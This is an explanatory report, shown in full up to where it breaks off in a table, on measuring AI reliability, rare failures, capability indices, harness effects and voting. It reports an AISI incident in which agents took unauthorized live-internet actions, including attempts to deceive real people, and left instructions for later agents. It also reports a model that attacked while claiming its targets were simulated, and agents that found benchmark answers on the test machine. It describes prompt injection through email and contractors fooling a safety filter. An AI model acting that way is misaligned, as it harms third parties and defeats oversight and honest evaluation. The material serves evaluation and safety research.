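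Both searches have to find an input that triggers the output, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. With a cryptographic hash function, for example, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but every output is about equally likely. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need an example of a failure. Their main version records the model's internal values, or activations, on random inputs, splits each record into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this could produce about 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may trigger the target output even if none of the random inputs did. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

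In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were better than random sampling. Many of the estimates were zero, which the accuracy measure could not handle, so they adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities. The comparison relied on this adjustment, which a company could not make because it would not know those probabilities.

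*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a measure that can score estimates of zero. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no example and returned zero, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate their probability. The paper also added a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It keeps the cases that come closest to the target, creates new cases near them, and repeats. If each round keeps the closest tenth, eight rounds would reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million.

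Splitting was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates were considered about equally bad. When underestimates were considered much worse, activation extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. A company worried about deleted records might therefore prefer activation extrapolation, while a company deciding which of many small faults to fix might prefer splitting.

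All of this work concerned single tokens from very small models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to complete answers, including from models with several billion parameters or more. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a related method for AI agents, which retrains a copy of the model to misbehave and needs no initial examples of the failure.

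These methods need access to the model's internal workings, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. They also produce severe failures on purpose, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this can be dangerous even during a test.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

An earlier project tried to remove rare failures as well as measure them. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), at the nonprofit Redwood Research, built a system designed to continue a story by one sentence without injuring a character. A language model proposed sentences, and a second model, the filter, rejected any that seemed to involve an injury. A failure was an injury that the filter let through.

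The researchers first trained the filter on ordinary story excerpts. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, in which they looked for the filter's mistakes and added them to the training data. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter missed. In the second, a language model paraphrased the contractors' examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter and suggested replacements.

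On 100,033 new, ordinary excerpts, the final filter missed 2 of the 2,447 that contained injuries. That is about 1 in 1,200 excerpts with injuries, or 1 in 50,000 excerpts overall. With only two misses, the exact 95 percent interval for the miss rate runs from about 1 in 10,000 excerpts with injuries to 1 in 340. The filter missed so few because it was very strict, and it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Human raters still judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

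Yet contractors could still fool the final filter. Adversarial training raised the average time this took from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining mistakes were often on subtle passages, such as one that only implied that a character's father had died.

The ordinary test could not detect this improvement. The filter had also missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries before adversarial training, so its measured failure rate stayed the same while the time needed to fool it doubled.

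Ziegler and colleagues suggested multilevel splitting as a better way to measure such low failure rates, and Parulekar and Liu have since adapted it to language models. Wu and Hilton explain how measurement could also help with training. Training a model to lower a failure rate estimated by importance sampling is essentially adversarial training, because the estimate depends on finding failures. Activation extrapolation might let developers reduce failures that no search has found, though none of these researchers has shown this yet.

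### Accidents and attacks

An average failure rate weights each input by how often ordinary customers send it, so it measures accidental failures. A strange sentence that nobody would type by chance counts for almost nothing, but an attacker who discovers that it makes the system fail can send it every day and post it online for others to use.

Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose an AI assistant reads a company's email, and an attacker uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message in the hope that the assistant will obey them. If the assistant resists 99.9 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With 5,000 messages, the chance is over 99 percent. Judging the risk therefore requires knowing both the resistance rate and the number of attempts an attacker can make.

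Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests to measure how much repetition helps in finding rare failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, using its most likely words. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. The researchers used no tricks to get around the models' safety training.

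Another model judged which answers were harmful, and at 10,000 answers per request, even very rare grading errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Only 17.9 percent of requests to Olmo had a flagged answer, so if the judge makes mistakes equally often on every model, its false-alarm rate can't be above about 1 in 50,000. That rate would explain only a small part of the result for Llama.

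The number of attempts or hours of work an attacker needs for a first success, such as the contractors' 26 minutes, is more informative than an average rate. But that measure depends on who is attacking. Ziegler and colleagues found that members of their own team could produce more blatant failures than the contractors did, because the team members searched differently.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to expose its weaknesses, shows where and how the model fails but not how often it would fail on ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A company whose system faces both customers and attackers has to measure the risk of accidental failures separately from the risk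 of attacks.

### Failures that the score does not count

Some failures go unnoticed because the grader doesn't check for them. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a case from its own work in its *Incident Report*. Agents built on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge across 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized and that targeted real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, including attempts to deceive people, and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

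A pass rate for such a challenge measures how often agents complete it, not whether they tried to deceive anyone along the way. AISI discovered the problem because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff then reviewed the records of all the runs.

The behavior appeared in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, so it was not rare under these conditions. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not appear in any runs with the other five models.

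These figures are a poor guide to how often the behavior would occur elsewhere. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. The usual formulas based on the number of trials don't apply when one failure makes the next more likely.

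An evaluator might dismiss such behavior if the agent believed that everything in the test was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were not real, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat unwanted behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

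AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions during a run. It is also checking its past evaluations for similar behavior that nobody noticed at the time.

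## Whether rising pass rates show growing general capability

Rare failures matter most to a company deciding how to use one system. People also cite rising pass rates across many benchmarks as evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable in general.

The claim that rising pass rates show models improving "in general" adds something to the scores themselves only if "in general" includes tasks that no benchmark contains. If it does, a model with higher scores should also do better at work nobody has tested it on, and researchers can check whether that happens.

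### One scale for many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. This may be because a common factor, general capability, raises all their scores. The research organization Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure this factor.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

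$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope is how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steep when the tasks are about equally hard. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81, o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 5, they would score about 28, 80 and 96 percent.

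A computer estimates these numbers by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with scores on three or fewer. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. It can therefore cover a longer period than any single benchmark, since most become too easy within a few years.

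The scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 20 points is about as large as the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but a model at 150 isn't 15 percent more capable than one at 130.

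| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | set by definition |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

These values come from Epoch AI, which finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra listed its score as 167. The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so the index can't show which is more capable, but it clearly shows that both are far ahead of GPT-4.

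### How well one number predicts the scores

A single number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, which is evidence that the common factor is real. The formula explained, on average, 81 percent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on those with more than 25.

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which they had not used to produce the estimates. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models and tested it on the rest. The estimates explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test explained 62 percent. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though both it and most of METR's tasks involve software. A score that combines many benchmarks therefore seems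 to predict performance on new tasks better than most single benchmarks do.

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate across models of different ages because both rise over time. Among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones tend to know more words, because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models may be better at both math and coding because developers have spent more money on each. A correlation across several years doesn't show whether the gains came from this separate spending or from a single underlying ability.

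Comparing models of similar overall strength is a harder test, and it shows differences between them. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability estimates predicted, and worse on GeoBench, where models work with images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two factors explain most of the variation. One resembles general capability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and math.

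The evidence therefore supports a real common factor in existing benchmarks. How far that factor extends beyond them depends on what those benchmarks leave out.

### Selected tasks and uneven ability

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can present and grade cheaply. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards math and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism. The choice of benchmarks also affects how heavily each one is weighted in the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information.

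A model can score well on a general index and still do poorly at a particular kind of work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) in September. On the tax benchmark in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Fable 5.1 passed 9.6 percent of attempts and Astra passed 4.8 percent. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8 percent. The tasks require an agent to investigate a client's records and notice issues the client may have missed. An attempt must reach 95 percent on the grading criteria to pass, and a lower threshold might make the models look much better. Surge AI also sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Even so, the two models that tied on the general index clearly differed in their skill at tax work.

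Learning on the job is another possible gap. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve over repeated attempts, and reports that they struggle to learn from experience. A new employee with excellent exam results would still be of limited use in many jobs if they could not learn from practice. Humanity's First Exam shows that performance is also uneven on easy tasks, as models that solve advanced math problems still sometimes miscount objects in a picture.

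### Training towards the test

Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at, and they can improve a score without improving much else. They can collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or adjust an agent's instructions, tools and time limits after reviewing its failures. Nadgir and colleagues call the second practice benchmark-specific adaptation. Developers can do both without cheating, and may not notice how closely the agent has come to fit the test.

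In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind research papers. To test whether high scores depended on this kind of fit, the researchers used their second set of 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. The main set, which now has 39 tasks, covers computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Twelve agents running OpenAI models in Codex scored 84.6 to 97.4 percent on the main set and 84.2 to 100 percent on the second.

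This supports the general-capability view, because the agents' skill carried over to fields that the original benchmark didn't cover. But the test was narrow, since the agents did the same kind of work in both sets. It also had only 19 tasks, so each one is worth more than 5 percentage points. An agent that passed 17 of them has a 95 percent interval from 68.6 to 97.1 percent, so the results don't rule out a substantial drop.

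### The software around the model

A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent in the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the text the model can draw on as it works.

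The model did not become more capable between the two tests. Comparing an older model's score in the Standard harness with Astra's 99.9 percent would credit Astra with 37 points that came from the change of harness. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the score for comparing models. Progress by that measure was still very fast, since the best score was 0.5 percent when the benchmark was released in March.

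Whether 62.7 or 99.9 percent better describes Astra's capability depends on what "capability" means. If it means what a system can do under good conditions, 99.9 percent is better, because managing context is a general aid and doesn't give away the solutions. The higher score also matters more to a customer who gets Astra with the same features, but a customer who uses a different harness can't assume Astra will do as well.

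Results on CORE-Bench show that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. CORE-Agent and OpenCode are open-source harnesses that work with models from several companies.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

The reasoning settings also differed somewhat between columns, but GPT-5.4 scored 51.3 and 94.9 percent with the same setting. It read the answer from an image of a figure in 56 percent of its CORE-Agent runs and 1 percent of its Codex runs. Such readings were unreliable when the agent turned to them after giving up on the paper's code. Across all agents, 95.2 percent of runs that repaired a specific fault in the code succeeded, compared with 67.8 percent of runs that rewrote the code from scratch. Agents repaired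 specific faults far more often in Codex than in CORE-Agent.

These effects can be present even when scores are equal. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent on the same 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but on 12 of them it passed in one harness and failed in the other. It passed each task in at least one of the three harnesses it used, and so did GPT-5.4. Both models could therefore do every task with the right harness, though nobody could have known in advance which one to choose for each task.

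### Progress near the ceiling

So far, the problem has been that scores can rise faster than general capability. Near 100 percent, the opposite can happen. In the formula behind the ECI, equal gains in capability produce equal gains in the log-odds of success, which for a pass rate $s$ are

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$$

Suppose that each year's new model gains 2.3 log-odds on a benchmark, starting from a pass rate of 50 percent.

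| Year | Log-odds | Pass rate | Gain in points | Failures in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | — | 5,000 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 90.9% | 40.9 | 911 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 99.0% | 8.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 99.90% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 99.99% | 0.09 | 1 |

The failure rate keeps falling by about a factor of ten each year, even though progress seems to stop after the second year on a chart of pass rates. Measured in log-odds, the gain from 99 to 99.99 percent is about as large as the gain from 50 to 99 percent.

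Log-odds can mislead in a different way, by making tiny differences look important. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, going from 998 to 999 passes adds 0.69 log-odds. In the middle of the scale, the same gain requires 167 additional passes, from 500 to 667. One task with a wrong answer key can therefore change the log-odds near the top as much as 167 tasks do in the middle. At 1,000 passes, the log-odds are infinite, although the system may still fail one in several hundred similar tasks.

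Pass rates can also level off because the benchmark has no more tasks that are hard for current models. On the main CORE-Bench set, five successive OpenAI models in Codex, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, failed 6, 5, 2, 1 and 2 of the 39 tasks. The early drop in failures suggests real improvement, but the last few results can't show whether it continued. An agent would probably pass all 39 tasks whether it was 99 percent reliable (about a 68 percent chance) or 99.9 percent reliable (about a 96 percent chance).

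To tell whether a model is still improving steadily or has nearly exhausted the tasks, an evaluator needs either many more tasks of the same kind, which would show whether the failure rate is still falling, or harder tasks, which would show whether the model can do anything new. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly, while those with shallower curves can distinguish models over a wider range. The index can keep rising after one benchmark is saturated because newer, harder benchmarks can still register improvement.

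### The Princeton reliability study

Even a genuine rise in capability may not bring an equal rise in reliability. The closest study of this covered here is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. For the final version, published at the ICML conference in 2026, they tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 of GAIA's general-assistant tasks and the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors.

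Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how the model chose words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. They also tested each agent with five rewordings of every task, with changes to the format of its data and tools, and with simulated faults such as a tool that stops responding. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

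From these runs, the researchers calculated scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Consistency is the average of three parts. The most important here is outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated runs end the same way. If $p$ is the share of its runs that passed, a task scores

$$(2p-1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1. A task it passes in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one it passes in three scores 0.04. The other two parts measure whether the agent takes similar actions each time and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

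Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with ordinary accuracy. For reworded instructions, it is

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with reworded tasks}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}},\,1\right)$$

The researchers calculated the same ratio for faults and for changed formats, and averaged the three.

Predictability measures how well the agent's confidence matches its results. If $c_i$ is its confidence on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over $T$ tasks

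$$P = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

An agent that fails a task loses 0.81 if it said it was 90 percent sure of success, but only 0.01 if it said 10 percent.

Safety is one minus the chance that the agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity of the violations:

$$S = 1-P(\text{violation})\times E(\text{severity}\mid\text{violation})$$

The overall reliability score is the average of the other three scores.

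Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Agents were much more reliable in some ways than in others. Most handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

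The final version corrects a mistake in how the preprint calculated outcome consistency. The old formula used an estimate of variance that was too large for this purpose, so any task without five identical results scored zero, even if the agent had passed it four of the five times. The preprint's results therefore make agents look less consistent than the new formula would. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from copies online, and blocked access to both before the final runs.

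The new formula is also biased. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of passing a task, the score should be 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2 because the results don't split evenly. According to Princeton University, the score describes the actual runs and does not estimate the underlying chance. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that scores from different numbers of runs are not comparable.

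The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each. The CORE-Bench results suggest that a different harness could change the findings considerably, and the researchers acknowledge this.

### Does reliability follow capability?

One objection to the Princeton study is that researchers don't need to measure reliability separately, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that never fails is perfectly consistent, and full confidence in its answers is always justified.

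In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at 100 percent accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from that level on realistic tasks and people keep writing harder benchmarks. Below 100 percent, if an agent keeps failing the same tasks, a company can fix the failures or send those tasks to a person, but it can't do this when the failures fall on different tasks each time. An agent with a high score can also do much worse when the wording of a task changes.

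The published scores support the objection more than this reply suggests. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92. The last-place agent has an accuracy of 16.7 percent and a reliability score of 0.69, while the first-place agent has 74.6 percent and 0.87. From last place to first, the failure rate falls by about 70 percent and the distance from perfect reliability falls by 58 percent, from 0.31 to 0.13, so by this measure reliability doesn't lag so far behind accuracy.

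Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. An agent that always claims to be certain has a predictability score equal to its accuracy, and on τ-bench all the agents were severely overconfident. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in reliability between the first and last agents. Rabanser and colleagues say they designed their measures so that accuracy gains would not automatically lead to reliability gains, but the design achieves this better for robustness than for predictability.

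Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, but not linearly. The agent with 16.7 percent accuracy has one of the higher scores, 0.80, because it reliably fails. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, has 50.3 percent accuracy. As accuracy approaches 100 percent, outcomes can vary less. If $\mu$ is the pass rate, outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2\mu-1)^2$, the value it takes when the agent has the same success rate on every task.

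| Pass rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency | pass^100 at that consistency | pass^10,000 at that consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 37% | about 0 |
| 99.99% | 0.9996 | 99% | 37% |

At a 99 percent pass rate, every agent scores at least 0.96 on this measure, so the scores barely distinguish one agent from another. Their pass^100 can still be anywhere from 37 to 99 percent, as with the erratic and consistent systems described earlier. At 99.99 percent, the same range appears over 10,000 repeats. High capability makes a separate measure of consistency redundant only when the number of repeats is small compared with the average number of tasks per failure. A company that runs a million tasks a day would still need to know how failures are distributed.

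Nadgir and colleagues tested whether accuracy and consistency are linked on CORE-Bench by running five OpenAI models in Codex five more times each. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in the amount of text they processed. This supports the objection, but five models from one company are a small sample, and their average pass rate was 93 percent. At that level, outcome consistency on the Princeton formula can't fall below 0.74, so some of the link follows from the formula itself.

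The agents' confidence did not improve in the same way. They rated their chance of success at only 32.1 percent on average, although they passed 93 percent of the time. No agent seemed better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. Their confidence fell when commands produced errors, but the number of errors was unrelated to whether they succeeded. A capable agent can therefore be accurate and consistent and still be unable to predict when it will fail.

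On current evidence, more capable systems tend to be more consistent when pass rates are high, but they do not automatically get better at predicting their own failures. Robustness to rewording has to be tested separately, because a pass rate on one wording does not guarantee any minimum pass rate on another. Rabanser and colleagues point out that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms.

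### What a move from 99 to 99.99 percent shows

If a system's pass rate on one benchmark rises from 99 to 99.99 percent, and the measurement is sound, the system fails those tasks a hundredth as often. That is a large gain in reliability on that kind of work, but only weak evidence of greater general capability.

Several changes could have removed 99 of every 100 failures. The developer might have improved a skill that many other tasks require, trained the model on tasks similar to the ones it failed, or added a step to the harness that checks each answer and retries if the check fails. A customer with the same kind of tasks may not care which change the developer made, but only an improvement in a widely used skill would help much with other work.

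The formula behind the ECI can't settle how much general capability a rise from 99 to 99.99 percent represents. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, the rise implies a capability gain of about 0.92 units. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the gain would equal about 20 months of progress. With a slope of 1, it would equal more than eight years. Scores in the middle of the range mainly determine the slope, so there is little reason to trust the curve's exact shape at 99.99 percent.

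The index would hardly change. Because the fit minimizes squared errors in the scores, predicting 99 percent when the real score is 99.99 adds only about 0.0001 to the total error, while missing a score by 10 points adds a hundred times as much. Such an index measures progress mostly on benchmarks that are still difficult for models.

Results on other benchmarks are a better test of whether the gain is general. If the older system scored 20 percent on a second benchmark with a slope of 3, and the whole gain of 0.92 units were general, the new system should score about 80 percent there. If it still scores 20 percent, the improvement was probably specific to the first benchmark. A rise across many benchmarks is much stronger evidence of general capability than a rise on one, especially if the benchmarks cover different kinds of work and the harness stays the same. Tasks that the developer has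 never seen would strengthen the evidence further, because training towards the test could less easily explain success on them.

Evidence from real work would help most, since that is what people usually care about. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind after CORE-Bench scores had stopped distinguishing the best agents. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers, working either alone or with an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex) by random assignment. Working alone took about 2.1 times as long. Five of the 25 attempts without the agent reached the three-hour limit, while none of the 25 with it did. In 19 of the attempts with the agent, it did all the work after setup.

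The experiment suggests that high benchmark scores translated into useful help with the same kind of work. But the researchers could measure only how much time the agent saved, not how often it was wrong, because they had no verified answers to compare the results with.

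## Raising reliability and deciding on release

Companies rarely deploy a model without adding checks, such as a program that validates the output, a second model that repeats the work, or a person who approves it. With these checks, the system can fail less often than the model alone. If a model is 99 percent reliable and the checks catch 90 percent of its failures, the system is 99.9 percent reliable, not counting correct work that the checks block by mistake.

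### Voting

One kind of check has several systems do the same task and takes the majority's answer. If three systems each succeed 99 percent of the time and fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

so the majority is right about 99.97 percent of the time. But suppose that half of each system's failures are on tasks that all three get wrong. Voting can't fix those, so the majority still fails on 0.5 percent of tasks, and reliability rises only to about 99.5 percent.

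| Share of each system's failures common to all three | Reliability of the majority | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 1% | 99.96% | 1 in 2,550 |
| 10% | 99.88% | 1 in 805 |
| 50% | 99.49% | 1 in 197 |
| All | 99% | 1 in 100 |

Adding more systems to the vote would remove only the failures that the systems don't share. To reach 99.99 percent reliability by voting, systems that are each 99 percent reliable must share less than 1 percent of their failures.

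The table assumes that systems that fail on the same task give the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, the disagreement can at least alert a person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

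These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure what share of failures the models have in common. They show that comparing two models' answers would miss many of their joint failures. Matching wrong answers were more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A company that picks the most accurate models for its panel may therefore get models that make similar mistakes.

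Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often missed the correct answer because the models that were wrong tended to choose the same option. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably also lowered the score.

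*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. These make up about 1.3 percent of the questions, so no vote among those models could reach 99 percent accuracy on the full set. Newer models would probably miss fewer, and some of the 160 may have faulty answer keys.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when errors are independent and a vote follows every small step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting after each move to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got roughly one move in 1,000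 wrong, so without voting it would have made about 1,000 errors.

They gave each move to a fresh call to the model, which received only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. For every move, their program collected answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with independent probability $p$, and all wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

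$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each answer has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35 percent chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Requiring a lead of three would raise the chance to about 99.9 percent. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system made no errors.

Their program also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. These were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

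The puzzle suited this method unusually well. It was already divided into small steps, and the strategy in the prompt determined the right move at each one. All the necessary information fitted in a short prompt, so earlier mistakes could not build up in a long record. A program could count the votes because correct answers to a step were identical. Errors were also close to independent. When the model attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it got no step wrong both times.

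Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and they leave making the plan to future work. Many jobs lack the features that helped here. If a model misunderstands a refund policy, it will probably repeat the misunderstanding in every vote. If it gets a step right only 40 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three would lower its success rate on that step to 23 percent.

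### Human review

To raise reliability from 99 percent to 99.99 percent, human reviewers must catch 99 percent of the failures, or 99 of the 100 failures in 10,000 tasks.

Careful people can fall far short of this. The maintainers of the BIRD database benchmark, for example, had changed only 31 percent of the faulty tasks that other researchers found in a sample. Reviewers with that catch rate would raise 99 percent reliability to only 99.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the maintainers were correcting test questions, not approving an AI system's work, and they may have known about errors they left alone.

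Reviewers also have trouble staying alert when failures are rare. Psychologists have found that people who search images for a target, as baggage screeners do, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Someone who reads 200 outputs a day from a system that is 99.99 percent reliable will see a failure about once every 50 days, and may stop expecting them.

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known failures among the real outputs. If reviewers catch all of 299 planted failures, the company can be 95 percent confident that they catch more than 99 percent of failures of that kind. At ten planted failures a day, the test would take about a month, and it would also give reviewers something to find. But real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

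### Handing over the difficult cases

A system can also abstain by passing a task to a person instead of completing it. This lowers the failure rate on the tasks it keeps but also lowers its coverage, the share of tasks it completes. For example, a system that would fail 100 of 10,000 tasks could hand over the ones where its confidence is lowest.

| Tasks handed over | Failures among them | Coverage | Failure rate on the rest |
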